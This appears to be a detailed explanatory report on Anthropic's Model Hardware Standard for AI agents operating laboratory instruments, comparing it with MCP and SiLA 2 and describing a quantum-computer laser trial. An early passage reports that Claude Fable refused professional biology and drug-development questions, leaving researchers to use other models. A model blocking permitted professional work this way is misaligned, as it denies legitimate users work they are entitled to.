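In late June 2026, while the work on MHS was still private, Anthropic set out a plan for Claude to run scientific workflows as well as help plan them. That month it also launched Claude Science, which the company says brings together the software researchers use most, provides computing resources and produces auditable records. Like Claude for Life Sciences, it covered the part of research done on a computer.

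On the day it announced MHS, Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 Claude subscriptions. Standard subscriptions were free for a year, and ones with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. To qualify, a laboratory had to belong to an academic or non-profit institution, and its head had to apply. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which had mostly supported biologists, opened to other fields and offered up to $50,000 in credits per project.

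While Anthropic was making it easier for agents to operate biology equipment, most biologists and chemists could not use its strongest models for this work. Claude Fable, a more capable family than Claude Opus, blocked professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help somebody cause harm. Researchers in these fields had to use Opus models, except for the first few participants in a separate access programme that Anthropic was setting up with the US government.

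### "First move into physical AI"

Forlini called MHS Anthropic's "first move into physical AI", a loose term for AI that acts on the physical world through machines. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic AI tool conducts physical scientific experiments* described it as the company's first tool designed to operate in the physical world. Both descriptions are reasonable for a product but wrong for Anthropic's research, because Project Fetch had put Claude to work on a robot about a year earlier, in August 2025.

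Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which investigates what advanced models could do and what risks might follow, ran Project Fetch to study how models like Claude might come to affect the physical world. The project produced nothing for customers to install, whereas laboratories could apply to use MHS on their own equipment.

Others had also connected Claude to hardware before Anthropic offered a way to do it. A Berkeley team connected it to an electron microscope in 2025 with TEM Agent, and Anthropic acknowledged at the launch of MHS that many developers already used Claude Code with individual pieces of equipment. MHS was new in trying to standardize these connections.

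### Scientific aims and commercial interests

Kemeny presented MHS as a step towards compressing "a century of progress" into a decade. Buntz compares this with a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In both cases, science would move about ten times as fast.

MHS could supply only part of that speedup. Suppose a project lasts 20 weeks, with four spent connecting equipment. If MHS removed all four, the project would take 16 weeks and run 1.25 times as fast. To make the project ten times as fast by itself, MHS would have to remove 18 weeks. Agents that work overnight or choose better experiments could save more time, but cells still need time to grow and many reactions cannot be hurried. The prediction therefore depends mostly on what AI models can contribute to research once they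 have access to the equipment.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to enter laboratories. pharmaphorum, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that it was seeking new uses in manufacturing, robotics and pharmaceuticals ahead of a planned stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. When it launched Claude for Life Sciences, Anthropic said drug companies were already using Claude for research and for business tasks such as sales. It named Deloitte, Accenture and several other consultancies as partners that would help companies adopt Claude.

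Anthropic may benefit commercially from giving away the standard, even though it also works with competitors' models. Anthropic earns money when people use Claude, and an agent that supervises experiments day and night would use it a great deal. A common standard could enlarge the market for such agents, and Anthropic would have a head start in it. The free subscriptions could also bring in revenue if laboratories pay to continue them after the first year. Anthropic has not described its strategy in these terms.

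Anthropic's wish to free scientists from depending on one equipment maker fits both motives. Cool told Forlini that proprietary laboratory systems are "very brittle" and often fail to meet scientists' needs, a complaint many researchers share. If MHS succeeds, instrument makers will also have less control over the software that runs their machines, and companies that sell AI models will have more room to compete for that control.

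## How MHS describes a device and lets an agent control it

MHS adds a layer of software between a laboratory instrument and an AI model. Anthropic only outlined the design at launch, and partners such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and MBF Bioscience described parts of it based on their own products. These accounts cover the purpose of each part, but not the exact format of any message.

### The driver and its basic commands

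An MHS driver sits between the agent and whatever interface the device already has. The agent uses the same kind of command for every device, and the driver converts it into a form that device accepts. Anthropic gives "get temperature" as an example of a read command and "set temperature" as an example of a write command. At Carnegie Mellon, the driver presumably turns a command to the robotic arm into a job file in a folder, and a command to the plate reader into a click on an on-screen button.

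Reading and writing values can also control machines that perform actions, such as shaking plates or taking pictures. Device-control software commonly does this by treating an action as a value. For example, a program writes "on" to an entry called "shaking" and reads the entry later to find out whether the shaker is still running. The shared dictionary at Janelia, from which MHS grew, would allow this too. Anthropic mentions read and write only as examples, so MHS may include other commands, such as one that starts an operation.

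A small set of commands can still give access to many settings. MBF Bioscience is testing an MHS interface for ScanImage, its microscope program. The company says an agent can use the interface before a session to configure the shape of the scan, its timing, the signals that trigger it and the channels to record. During the session, the agent can read images as they arrive, along with the region, channel and time of each. It can also monitor the microscope's progress and condition, which helps to distinguish a slow run from a failing one.

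ScanImage checks the whole configuration before it prepares the microscope to record, and it allows only a short list of settings to change during a run. A write command can therefore fail because of the value or because of what the device is doing at the time.

*Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, a robotics forum post by the developer of a language for robot instructions, places MHS at the lowest layer of a robot's software. It compares MHS with URDF and SDF, two file formats that describe a robot's parts and joints. On this reading, MHS describes the device and passes commands to it, while other software plans the work. The developer inferred this from the announcement, without the specification.

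### Finding devices on a network

Without discovery, someone has to give the agent a list of devices and their network addresses, and update it whenever the laboratory adds or moves a device. Anthropic says that MHS drivers present all devices in a common format, which lets agents and other equipment detect them and exchange data over a network. It has not explained how this works.

Devices in such systems usually either announce themselves to the network or register with a central directory. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains that each robot using AWS's software announces itself and then sends heartbeats, short regular messages that show it is still connected. An agent that joins late can see which robots are present without anyone maintaining a central list. AWS says discovery on an MHS network will go through the same part of its software, but this does not establish which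 method MHS itself uses.

An agent can also miss practical details during discovery. For example, it may find a heater without learning that the heater already holds a colleague's samples, unless the driver includes an entry for this and somebody keeps it up to date.

### Tags and the reference file

Once the agent has found a device, it learns how to use it partly from tags, the plain-language notes in the driver. Users can type the tags themselves or, according to Anthropic, have an agent interview them about their equipment. For a robotic arm, the interviewing agent might ask how much the arm weighs, what it usually carries and what stands within its reach. An interview could bring out facts that experienced users would not think to write down, but a wrong answer would also go into the driver unless somebody checked it.

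TNW reports that a manufacturer could also use an MHS file to limit the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm. The manufacturer knows how fast the arm can safely move but not that a laboratory has a shelf beside it, so a good description needs information from both. The forum post argues for a separate set of limits for each site, so that a laboratory can be stricter than the manufacturer. Anthropic has not explained how MHS combines information from the manufacturer and the laboratory, or which takes priority if they conflict.

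The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Anthropic overstates the file's completeness when it says the file gives the agent "everything it needs to know to operate the device", since Claude still needed human help with the foaming samples at Genentech. Foaming depends on the liquid as well as the machine, so a description of the liquid handler alone could easily leave it out.

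A safety limit that exists only as text in the file, such as a statement that an arm should stay below half speed, works only if the agent reads and follows it. If the driver instead checks every requested speed against a stored limit, an excessive request fails whatever the agent does.

Anthropic says limits "will be enforced", which suggests a check in the driver. AWS, MBF Bioscience and the quantum-computer maker QuEra (2026) all write, in almost the same words, that devices declare bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and that agents operate within them by default. None of them explains how a plain-language note becomes a numerical check, or whether the user enters the numbers separately. The words "by default" also leave open whether somebody can turn the limits off.

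### An illustration with a heater

The following example is invented and does not use MHS syntax. The device is a heating block that can also cool, with a declared range of 4 to 70 °C. A user has added a note that the block warms slowly.

| Step | Agent's request | Driver's reply | Effect on the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | List the devices on this network | Heating block 1 | None |
| Describe | Get the reference file for heating block 1 | Measures: current temperature. Adjustable: target temperature, 4 to 70 °C. Note: allow about ten minutes to warm from room temperature to 60 °C | None |
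| Read | Get current temperature | 22 °C | None |
| Set | Set target temperature to 37 °C | OK | Starts warming |
| Read | Get current temperature | 29 °C | Still warming |
| Set | Set target temperature to 95 °C | Error: the maximum is 70 °C | Continues towards 37 °C |

The reply "OK" means only that the driver has accepted the new target. The block takes several minutes to reach 37 °C, so the agent has to keep reading the current temperature until it reaches the target, and only then start the incubation.

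An agent could plausibly request 95 °C from the wrong device, because the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a common way of copying DNA, uses roughly that temperature to separate the two strands. In this example, the driver compares 95 °C with the declared maximum and returns an error without sending anything to the block. The error includes the limit, so the agent can look for a device that reaches a higher temperature.

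Some control software instead changes an excessive value to the nearest permitted one. Here, that would mean heating the block to 70 °C, which would not damage the block but would leave the sample at a temperature nobody had requested. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether all MHS drivers return an error instead.

A declared range also gives little information about what is in the block, so a request for 65 °C would pass the check even though that temperature ruins many proteins.

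### Three ways to send commands

Anthropic lists three ways for an agent to control MHS devices: MCP, the command line and code files. It recommends code files for long tasks and for operating devices faster than the agent can reason. It does not say how to choose between MCP and the command line, but their general features suggest an answer.

Through MCP, the agent sends a structured request, such as one for the heating block's temperature, and receives a structured reply. This suits AI applications that can use MCP tools but cannot run programs on the laboratory's computer. On the command line, the agent types short text commands into a terminal, which is how coding agents such as Claude Code already do much of their work.

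A code file is a script that chains driver commands for one or more devices. For the heating block, the agent could write a script that sets the target to 37 °C and reads the temperature every second. Once the block reaches the target, the script starts a shaker, waits 30 minutes and stops the shaker. The agent can save the file and reuse it, and the script runs without further input from the model.

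Anthropic says the three methods together let a user coordinate several devices with one line of code. That line presumably runs a longer script that the agent or a person has already written.

Ordinary programs can use the drivers too. MBF Bioscience says its MHS interface is open to "other software clients" as well as to agents. A laboratory could therefore have an agent write and test a script, then run the script for months without an AI model.

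### Why a model cannot steer fast equipment directly

An agent that controls a device step by step has to receive each reading, decide what to do and send a command, and the equipment may keep moving in the meantime. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while language models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. The robot would need roughly 200 to 400 commands in the time a model took to send one.

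The team therefore paused its simulator while the models decided what to do, to find out how well they could control a robot if speed did not matter. The team gave the models several methods, including direct control, in which the model chooses every movement, and programmatic control, in which it writes a Python program that determines them.

On a simulated version of the four-legged robot from Project Fetch, direct control was difficult for all the models even with the pauses, but many did well when they wrote a program. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview each wrote one that kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. Code therefore has advantages besides speed. A program can apply the same formula to every sensor reading, while a model controlling the joints directly has to recalculate each time.

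These programs were less reliable outside the conditions the models had developed them in. When the researchers varied the robot's starting position to include lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand up. Only a few models achieved a stable balance on their first attempt, and most needed to see a failure and revise the program.

#### Equipment that can wait

Speed matters much less for a robotic arm fixed to a bench, because the arm can hold its position while the model decides. Berman and colleagues name laboratory automation as a plausible use for such an arm. The models in their study were still poor at controlling one directly, completing 0 to 5.5 percent of a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

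Newer models are considerably better. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., November 2026) analysed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlling robots across 12 sets of manipulation tasks. The model chose each movement from camera images, then received new images after the robot had carried it out. It completed 75.1 percent of the attempts in which no movement failed, and 40.3 percent of those with one or two failed movements. Almost half of its successful attempts included a failure that it later corrected.

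The model rarely chose the wrong object, and most of its failures were physical, such as poor grips. This suggests that an agent could soon handle some plate transfers directly, provided nothing else moves while it decides.

Better models do not remove the delay between commands. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in September that older doubts about language models controlling robots were "starting to melt away", but his *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) still lists delay as a limitation, caused by slow model reasoning and slow internet connections.

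How much the delay matters depends on what the laboratory equipment does in the meantime. A heating block stays warm and an incubation continues, but a drifting laser may get worse. At the speeds Berman and colleagues measured, a microscope recording 30 images per second would take 75 to 150 images while a model made one decision.

#### Moving the fast work into code

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the delay. *TypeGo* (2026) presents an operating system for robots run by AI agents, in which the model plans ahead while the robot carries out earlier steps. In its developers' tests, this halved the delay per step compared with planning each step separately. The paper calls the trade-off between a fast answer and a good one "fundamental".

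*Program Distillation* (2026) disputes this. A slow model can put its ability into a program beforehand, which can then respond quickly without calling the model. Both papers can be right about their own cases. A program works well when its author can anticipate what will happen, but a robot moving among people may need a model to handle surprises.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) combines reasoning and code. A model writes a Python program that controls a robot arm for a whole attempt, then studies the result and rewrites the program. The model never intervenes during an attempt because its answers are "slow, expensive, and non-deterministic". Non-deterministic means that the same input can produce different commands, a problem the agent on Berkeley's electron microscope also had.

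MHS agents can use code files to divide the work in a similar way. The agent writes the script, and ordinary software carries out each step.

Even a script may be too slow for the most demanding work, because an ordinary computer can interrupt a program for a few milliseconds to do something else. A laser-scanning microscope needs much finer timing than that. In ScanImage, an agent sets the timing and triggers in advance, and the microscope's own electronics presumably carry them out.

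### Learning to align a laser

Anthropic's main example of a code file comes from a test in which Claude aligned a laser. Claude repeatedly made an adjustment and checked a camera image to learn how its adjustments moved the beam. It then wrote a deterministic script, which follows fixed rules without calling the model. After that, Claude could align the laser with a single command.

Anthropic did not publish the script, but a simple one might work like this. Suppose two motors tilt a mirror that directs the beam, and Claude finds that each step of the first motor moves the spot 4 pixels to the right and 1 pixel up. Each step of the second moves it 1 pixel to the right and 5 pixels up. If the target is 20 pixels to the right of the spot and 24 pixels above it, the script has to find the number of steps for each motor, *a* and *b*:

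4*a* + *b* = 20
*a* + 5*b* = 24

The answer is four steps of each motor. The script moves the motors, takes another picture and corrects any remaining error.

If Claude needed 40 adjustments to learn these relationships and took 2.5 to 5 seconds to decide on each, the decisions alone would take 100 to 200 seconds. The script could then solve the equations almost instantly, so most of its running time would be spent moving the motors and taking pictures.

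The speed depends on the setup staying roughly the same. If somebody replaces the mirror or turns the camera, the script will calculate the wrong movements. A well-written script would detect that the error was not shrinking and stop, and the agent could then measure the relationships again. Anthropic did not report the laser script's success rate or how long it continued to work.

A script has the advantage that people can inspect it before they use it. QuEra, which also used Claude to write control software for a laser, describes the software as a "conventional, fully inspectable program". An engineer can read such a program, test it against known faults and keep a record of every change. It is much harder to establish in advance what a model will do in every situation.

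noze argues that in every published trial the agent's role was to produce a fixed script and then leave. This fits the laser work but not all of the other projects. At the University of Washington, for example, an agent watches the results of a PCR run as they arrive and stops the machine at the right moment. The machine heats and cools the sample in repeated cycles, which probably leaves enough time for the agent to make a decision.

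### MHS as a network layer in Strands Robots

AWS's integration shows how MHS could fit into software that already controls robots. Strands Robots is an open-source library that lets an agent use a robot like any other software tool. A developer can write one line of code to start a simulated industrial arm, then change one setting to send the same agent's commands to the real arm.

The library coordinates several robots by connecting them through what AWS calls a mesh, a network in which machines share their presence, current state and camera images. The mesh is off by default, and a developer turns it on for each robot. An agent can then request another robot's state, send it an instruction in plain language or trigger an emergency stop for the whole group.

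The developer can choose which system carries these messages. The default is Zenoh, which connects robots directly to one another on a local network. If the robots are in different places, AWS IoT Core can connect them through the cloud. In a pre-release version of the library, MHS is a third option. The developer selects it by setting one environment variable (a named value that a program reads from the computer it runs on) to "mhs", without changing the agent's code.

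With MHS selected, a real or simulated robot can appear on the same network as laboratory instruments. An agent might then coordinate a mobile robot with a plate reader, even though only the robot uses Strands. A laboratory could also test part of a procedure with a simulated arm before risking a real one. AWS has described these functions but has not published results from using them.

The agent's code can use the three options interchangeably, but they may not provide the same protection. Zenoh and IoT Core mainly carry messages, while an MHS device also declares limits on its use. If those limits exist only in the MHS driver, a developer who switches to Zenoh might let commands reach the robot without being checked against them. AWS does not say whether its library keeps the limits when a developer changes networks, so a laboratory would need to test this.

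### What Anthropic had not published

At the launch, Anthropic had not published four things that outside engineers would need to build or judge MHS equipment.

| Unpublished part | What outsiders could not determine without it |
|---|---|
| Full schema, the definition of every field and message | What a driver must include, which units it uses and how it reports errors |
| Licence | Whether a company may sell or modify MHS drivers, and on what terms |
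| Conformance tests | Whether drivers from different developers follow the standard in the same way |
| Security model | Who may send commands, how a device verifies their identity and how an owner withdraws access |

Participants in the research preview may have seen some of this material. Outside the preview, noze found several independent GitHub projects started in response to MHS, including one whose developers said they were building it while they waited for the real specification.

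The missing security model matters especially for devices that agents can find over a network. Isola warns that hackers might exploit the connection between a robot and an AI model in the cloud. When Strands Robots uses AWS IoT Core, it gives each robot its own certificate, a digital credential that proves the robot's identity. MHS may have something similar, but neither Anthropic nor its partners have publicly described one.

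On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's announcement still described the open-source release as a future step. By early December, there was no sign that Anthropic had published the schema, licence, conformance tests or security model.

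## How MHS differs from the Model Context Protocol and from SiLA 2

MHS overlaps with two existing open standards. MCP connects AI applications to other software, and SiLA 2 connects laboratory software to instruments. Both of those specifications are public, but for MHS the comparison has to rely on what Anthropic and its partners have said.

### How MCP works

MCP involves a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Code. A server gives the host access to something outside it, such as a database, and can run on the same computer or across the internet. The host creates a separate client to communicate with each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation with the user stays in the host, and one server cannot see into another.

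To find out what a server can do, the client sends it a "tools/list" request. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which defines the values the tool accepts. The host passes this list to the AI model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool that needs a location. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model can choose this tool, and the client then sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and "New York". The server returns the temperature and conditions, which the model uses in its answer.

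A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model is unlikely to be able to fix. A bad value, such as a departure date in the past, produces a normal reply with an error flag and an explanation, so the model can correct the value and try again. Servers must check every input. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

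### From internal project to foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, originally to solve a problem for the company's own teams. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, with the specification, development kits and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explained that MCP was needed because every new data source required its own custom link, and the company later gave much the same reason for MHS.

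Competitors adopted MCP too, and within a year it worked with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

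The latest version of the MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported then that the main development kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. The new version made MCP stateless, so each request carries all the information a server needs to interpret it. This lets a large online service send one user's requests to different copies of the same server.

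A laboratory usually has only one of each instrument, and a heater stays hot between requests. MCP allows for this, but the server has to keep track of the instrument's state. For a long run, the server could return an identifier that the model includes in later requests, as an online shop's server might do with a shopping basket.

The July version also broke compatibility with some existing software. The maintainers promised that features they were phasing out would keep working for at least twelve months, which is a short time for laboratory equipment. If MHS changes as much in its first two years, manufacturers that build early drivers into their instruments will have to keep updating them.

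### Setting a heating block to 37 °C

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to set the hypothetical heating block from the earlier example to 37 °C. The block accepts commands only over a serial cable, in its manufacturer's own format. The MHS half of this comparison is based on Anthropic's outline.

To connect the block through MCP alone, a developer reads the manual and writes code that sends commands over the cable. The developer then defines a tool, perhaps called "set_temperature", with a short description and an input schema that accepts only temperatures within the block's range, 4 to 70 °C. When the agent calls the tool with the value 37, the server checks the value, converts it into the manufacturer's format, sends it to the block and replies that the target is now 37 °C.

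With MHS, the code for the serial cable goes into the driver. The agent finds the block on the network, reads the block's reference file and sends a write command to set the target temperature. If the agent uses MCP, the command presumably passes through an MCP server that can relay commands to any MHS device, so nobody has to write a separate server for each instrument. Anthropic has not described this server.

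| What the command needs | Hand-written MCP server | MHS, reached through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| A way to find the block | User adds the server to the AI application | Agent finds the block on the network |
| An explanation of the block | Developer writes a tool description | Driver generates a reference file |
| A request | MCP tool call | MCP tool call containing an MHS command |
| A check on the value | Developer's code | Driver, using the declared limits |
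| A command the block accepts | Developer's code | Device-specific code in the driver |

In both cases, a person or an agent still has to write the device-specific code, unless an MHS driver for the block already exists.

A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News asked why an MCP wrapper could not do everything Anthropic described for MHS. For a single heater, a wrapper could do most of it, because a developer can put any useful fact in a tool's description, including how slowly the heater warms up. But MCP has no convention for describing hardware, so one laboratory might write a "set_temperature" tool that takes degrees Celsius and another a "heat" tool that takes kelvins. A language model can probably use both, but an ordinary script written for the first heater will fail on the second. Common commands would prevent this if MHS drivers also used the same names and units.

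MHS also lets devices exchange data directly. MCP isolates servers from one another by design, so if a camera and a microscope stage have separate servers, the host AI application has to relay data between them unless a developer links them another way. Bast told Buntz, "Any device that speaks MHS can talk to anything else that does." Direct exchange matters for a microscope that has to match each image to the position of its stage, because relaying every position through an AI application would be slow.

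However, code files make human approval harder. An MCP application can ask the researcher to confirm each tool call, including the one that turns on the heat. A code file may send hundreds of commands after a single approval, so the researcher has to judge the whole script before it runs.

### Does MHS depend on MCP?

Anthropic lists MCP as one of three ways to control MHS devices, alongside the command line and code files, and Buntz says that MHS is not limited to MCP. Forlini reported in Fortune that MHS is "built on" MCP, but Anthropic designed both, so its description is more reliable.

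AWS's integration also supports Anthropic's account. In AWS's robot library, MHS takes the place of Zenoh or AWS IoT Core as the network that connects the machines. Strands Agents describes reading, writing, discovery and shared state on this network without mentioning MCP. The shared dictionary at Janelia, where MHS began, did not need MCP either, since programs could read it directly from the computer's memory.

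An MHS device can therefore very probably work without MCP. Forlini may have meant that MHS extends the idea behind MCP, a comparison Anthropic encouraged. TNW quotes Kemeny as saying, "What MCP did for software, MHS will do for the hardware world." Until Anthropic publishes the specification, outsiders cannot rule out that MHS reuses parts of MCP's message format.

### MCP, SiLA 2 and MHS compared

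MHS is more similar to SiLA 2 than to the Model Context Protocol in how it handles hardware. Both MHS and SiLA 2 put a layer of software in front of an instrument, describe what the instrument can do and let other programs find it. The table's entries for MHS come from Anthropic and its partners.

| | MCP | SiLA 2 | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Connect AI applications to tools and data | Connect laboratory software to instruments | Let agents operate physical devices |
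| Device description | Tool descriptions and input schemas | Structured files listing commands and properties | Plain-language tags and a generated reference file |
| Discovery | Client asks a known server for its tools | Client searches the local network | Agents and devices find one another; method unpublished |
| Safety limits | Server must check inputs; no rules specific to hardware | Permitted range for each parameter; developer adds other checks | Declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops |
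| Fast control | Only if a developer builds a fast routine into a tool | Ordinary programs send the commands | Code files |
| Governance | Agentic AI Foundation | SiLA consortium | Anthropic, working with Janelia |
| Openness | Public specification | Public specification | Unpublished; access by application |

MHS and SiLA 2 overlap more on safety limits and device description than the table's wording suggests. UniteLabs, a core maintainer of SiLA 2, explains that an instrument's description includes units and constraints, which client software can use to reject a bad command before sending it. If the heating block had a SiLA 2 server, the researcher's own computer could reject a request for 95 °C. MHS appears to go further by covering interlocks and emergency stops, but Anthropic has not published the rules for either.

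SiLA 2 is well ahead of MHS on testing. UniteLabs says developers can use a shared test suite to prove that their software complies with the SiLA 2 standard, whichever programming language they use. SiLA 2 is also still being actively developed. SLAS rates its activity 5 out of 5, and noze found that developers had updated its C# code on 27 August, the day Anthropic announced MHS.

### The objection that laboratories already have standards

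Critics of MHS argue that laboratories need manufacturers to adopt existing standards, and that another standard will divide the effort. On Hacker News, one commenter listed several existing packages for controlling laboratory hardware and called MHS "the n+1 version". Others linked to an xkcd cartoon in which an attempt to replace 14 competing standards with a universal one results in 15. Another wished that Anthropic had started by surveying existing systems and what worked well in them. These comments are anonymous and mostly date from before anyone outside the preview could examine MHS, but the concern is reasonable. Anthropic's announcement does not mention SiLA 2 or OPC UA.

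People who work on laboratory automation were already asking for wider adoption of open standards before MHS appeared. The pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE published a series of articles urging the industry to align around them, with SiLA and LADS as the main protocols discussed. ZEISS, whose digital division belongs to the SiLA consortium and takes part at board level, argues in *R&D lab automation at scale* that standards "do not compete with AI - they enable it". It recommends SiLA 2 for research laboratories whose procedures often change, and LADS for those that need close links with manufacturing. The SiLA consortium does not seem to have responded publicly to MHS.

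Separately from MHS, the organisations that signed the July letter of intent want manufacturers to provide open connections on new instruments by 2027. UniteLabs expects this to mean built-in support for SiLA 2 and LADS. A manufacturer with a small software team may well do that work before adding support for MHS.

A manufacturer can support both SiLA 2 and MHS. An engineer who integrates instruments using SiLA 2 wrote in GitLab's *Software standards for instrument interoperability?* that Tecan was starting to build SiLA 2 into its instruments, and Tecan is now adding MHS support. But each standard needs its own testing and updates, and smaller companies may not want to maintain two.

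Critics also object to the limits on who can read the specification. Anthropic published MCP's specification the day MCP launched, but laboratories have to apply to see the one for MHS. "You shouldn't need permission to read a standard," one commenter wrote. Another suspected that Anthropic wanted time to train its own models on MHS before competitors could see it. No public evidence supports this, and AWS says access is limited while Anthropic and Janelia validate the safety design. The delay could still give Claude an advantage.

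### Descriptions written for a model

The best reply to the critics is that MHS describes devices for an AI model to read. noze argues that this description, which includes physical constraints and safety limits, is the main innovation, whereas earlier standards mainly let two machines communicate. SiLA 2 has no specific place to record facts such as a robot arm's weight, which MHS descriptions are meant to include.

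This reply has limits because language models can already read SiLA 2's descriptions, which include ordinary text. A laboratory can also give an agent the missing facts in a separate file, as the Berkeley team did for its electron microscope. MHS would keep these facts with the device, so every agent could find them in the same place. That is useful, but a smaller advance than a new way of controlling instruments.

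One Hacker News commenter argued that a model uses a command set more reliably if it was in the training data than if the model has to learn it from a manual on the spot. SiLA 2 has an advantage here for now, since its documentation has been public for years. MHS may need fewer instructions because it has so few basic commands, although the model still has to learn what each device's settings mean.

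Nobody seems to have published a direct test of MHS against SiLA 2. A laboratory could give the same model the same instrument and tasks, once with a SiLA 2 description and once with an MHS reference file, and count the errors. A third trial could add a page of the technician's notes to the SiLA 2 description. If the model made no more errors in the third trial than in the second, the benefit of MHS would come from the notes, and laboratories could get it without a new standard.

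Neither kind of description covers the sample. Burkhard Schaefer, a director of the SiLA consortium, notes in Scientific Computing World's *Burkhard Schafer* that laboratory information systems hold each sample's history but not the raw data, while instruments produce raw data "but have no context". An agent that heats a protein needs information from both.

### Could an MHS driver wrap a SiLA 2 device?

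Laboratories might be able to use MHS and SiLA 2 together. Anthropic says MHS works with any device that has a programmable interface, and a SiLA 2 server provides such an interface. UniteLabs sells small servers, called connectors, that make an instrument's functions available through SiLA 2 so that Python programs can call them. An MHS driver could presumably call the same functions, though neither Anthropic nor its launch partners described such a driver.

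People have already connected AI models to devices that use older standards. Glama's *SiLA MCP Server* lists an open-source program that lets Claude check the status of SiLA devices, list their commands and run them. The program needs a SiLA server that also has a web-style interface, and Glama had no ready-to-deploy release of it. The OPC Foundation's *Presidential Welcome June 2026* (2026) reports that an AI system at a trade fair used MCP to read a live value from a pH meter that supports OPC UA. Developers also write MCP servers for individual instruments. Didenco's *Building MCP Servers for Scientific Instruments* presents this as a way to modernise software that often dates from around 2005. None of these projects used MHS, but they suggest that translating between an agent and an older standard is practical.

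For the heated shaker in the protein assay, part of the translation would be simple. When the agent reads the temperature, the driver requests the matching SiLA 2 property. When the agent writes a new target, the driver calls the SiLA 2 command that sets it. The driver can copy the units and the permitted range from the SiLA 2 description.

A command that takes time is harder to translate. SiLA 2 reports progress while the shaker runs, and it can return a specific error if the door is blocked. A driver limited to read and write would need separate entries for starting the shaker, checking its progress and reporting errors. A careless translation might keep only "on" and "off", and the agent could then mistake a blocked door for a finished run.

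One program could probably generate basic MHS drivers for all SiLA 2 servers, because every server describes itself in a standard format. CETONI's software already generates control panels in a similar way. Users would only have to add the plain-language notes. Each instrument that gained SiLA 2 support to meet the 2027 deadline would then also be easier to connect to MHS.

The laboratory would still have to watch for commands that bypass the new layer. Suppose it sets a limit of 60 °C in the MHS driver to protect its samples, while the shaker's SiLA 2 server allows 70 °C. An agent using MHS cannot exceed 60 °C, but an older scheduling program connected directly to the SiLA 2 server still can. To protect the samples from both the agent and the program, the laboratory would have to set the 60 °C limit in the SiLA 2 server or in the shaker itself.

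## Trial on a quantum computer's laser, spring and summer 2026

QuEra builds quantum computers whose qubits, the basic units of quantum information, are atoms controlled by lasers. In spring 2026 it gave Claude control of about $700,000 of equipment on a test bench, within limits its engineers set. Claude first had to write a program to return a laser to the right frequency after a disturbance, and then had to find settings to keep the laser steadier. QuEra published more measurements than any other early user of MHS, although its accounts are inconsistent with each other in places.

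### What a laser lock does

An atom responds strongly to laser light only if the light's frequency is almost exactly right. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* gives an illustrative tolerance of 1 kilohertz in either direction. Infrared light at 800 nanometres oscillates about 375 trillion times per second, so a laser at that wavelength would have to stay within about three parts in a trillion of the right frequency. Vibration and changes in temperature and air pressure constantly shift a laser's frequency.

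A lock is a feedback system that keeps correcting the laser's frequency. The Pound-Drever-Hall method, one of the most common types, dates from 1983. It adds extra light signals called sidebands around the laser's main frequency, which make small fluctuations measurable (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024). The light goes to a pair of mirrors a fixed distance apart, and a detector converts the reflection into a voltage called the error signal. The voltage is zero when the laser is at the target frequency, positive on one side of it and negative on the other, so its sign shows which way to correct the laser.

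Physics students may learn to set up a basic lock of this kind as undergraduates. Setting up a very good one is harder, and *A practical guide to feedback control for Pound-Drever-Hall laser linewidth narrowing* (2024) notes that the necessary engineering experience is scattered across the literature.

QuEra's titanium-sapphire laser can produce a wide range of wavelengths. No single control has both the range and the precision to hold it at one of them, so three work together. A birefringent filter selects a broad region of wavelengths, and an etalon, a second optical filter, narrows that region. A piezo, which changes length with the voltage across it, makes the fast final corrections.

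### How a laser settles in the wrong mode

Light inside a laser circulates between mirrors and builds up only at frequencies where a whole number of wavelengths fits the path. Each of these frequencies is called a mode. If one circuit of the mirrors is 1.5 metres long, for example, neighbouring modes are 200 megahertz apart. A laser in the next mode can still be steady, even though its frequency is off target by 200,000 times the 1-kilohertz tolerance.

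QuEra compares the laser to a ball on a see-saw with several dips in it. A small knock moves the ball within its dip, and the fine controls bring it back. A large knock makes it jump to another dip, a jump physicists call a mode hop. Levelling the see-saw then leaves the ball in the wrong dip. Similarly, an operator can put every control back where it was and still have the wrong frequency.

To recover, the operator has to move a coarse control far enough to push the laser out of the wrong mode, then bring it back quickly to reach the right one. Finally, the operator has to check the wavelength against an absolute reference, because the feedback could appear to be working even if the light had the wrong frequency for the atoms.

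This took an expert 5 to 10 minutes, who had to work out what had moved and then carry out the right sequence by hand. At night, the expert first had to drive to the laboratory. QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances, and its Aquila computer was available more than 99 percent of the time. The trial concerned rarer and more severe faults.

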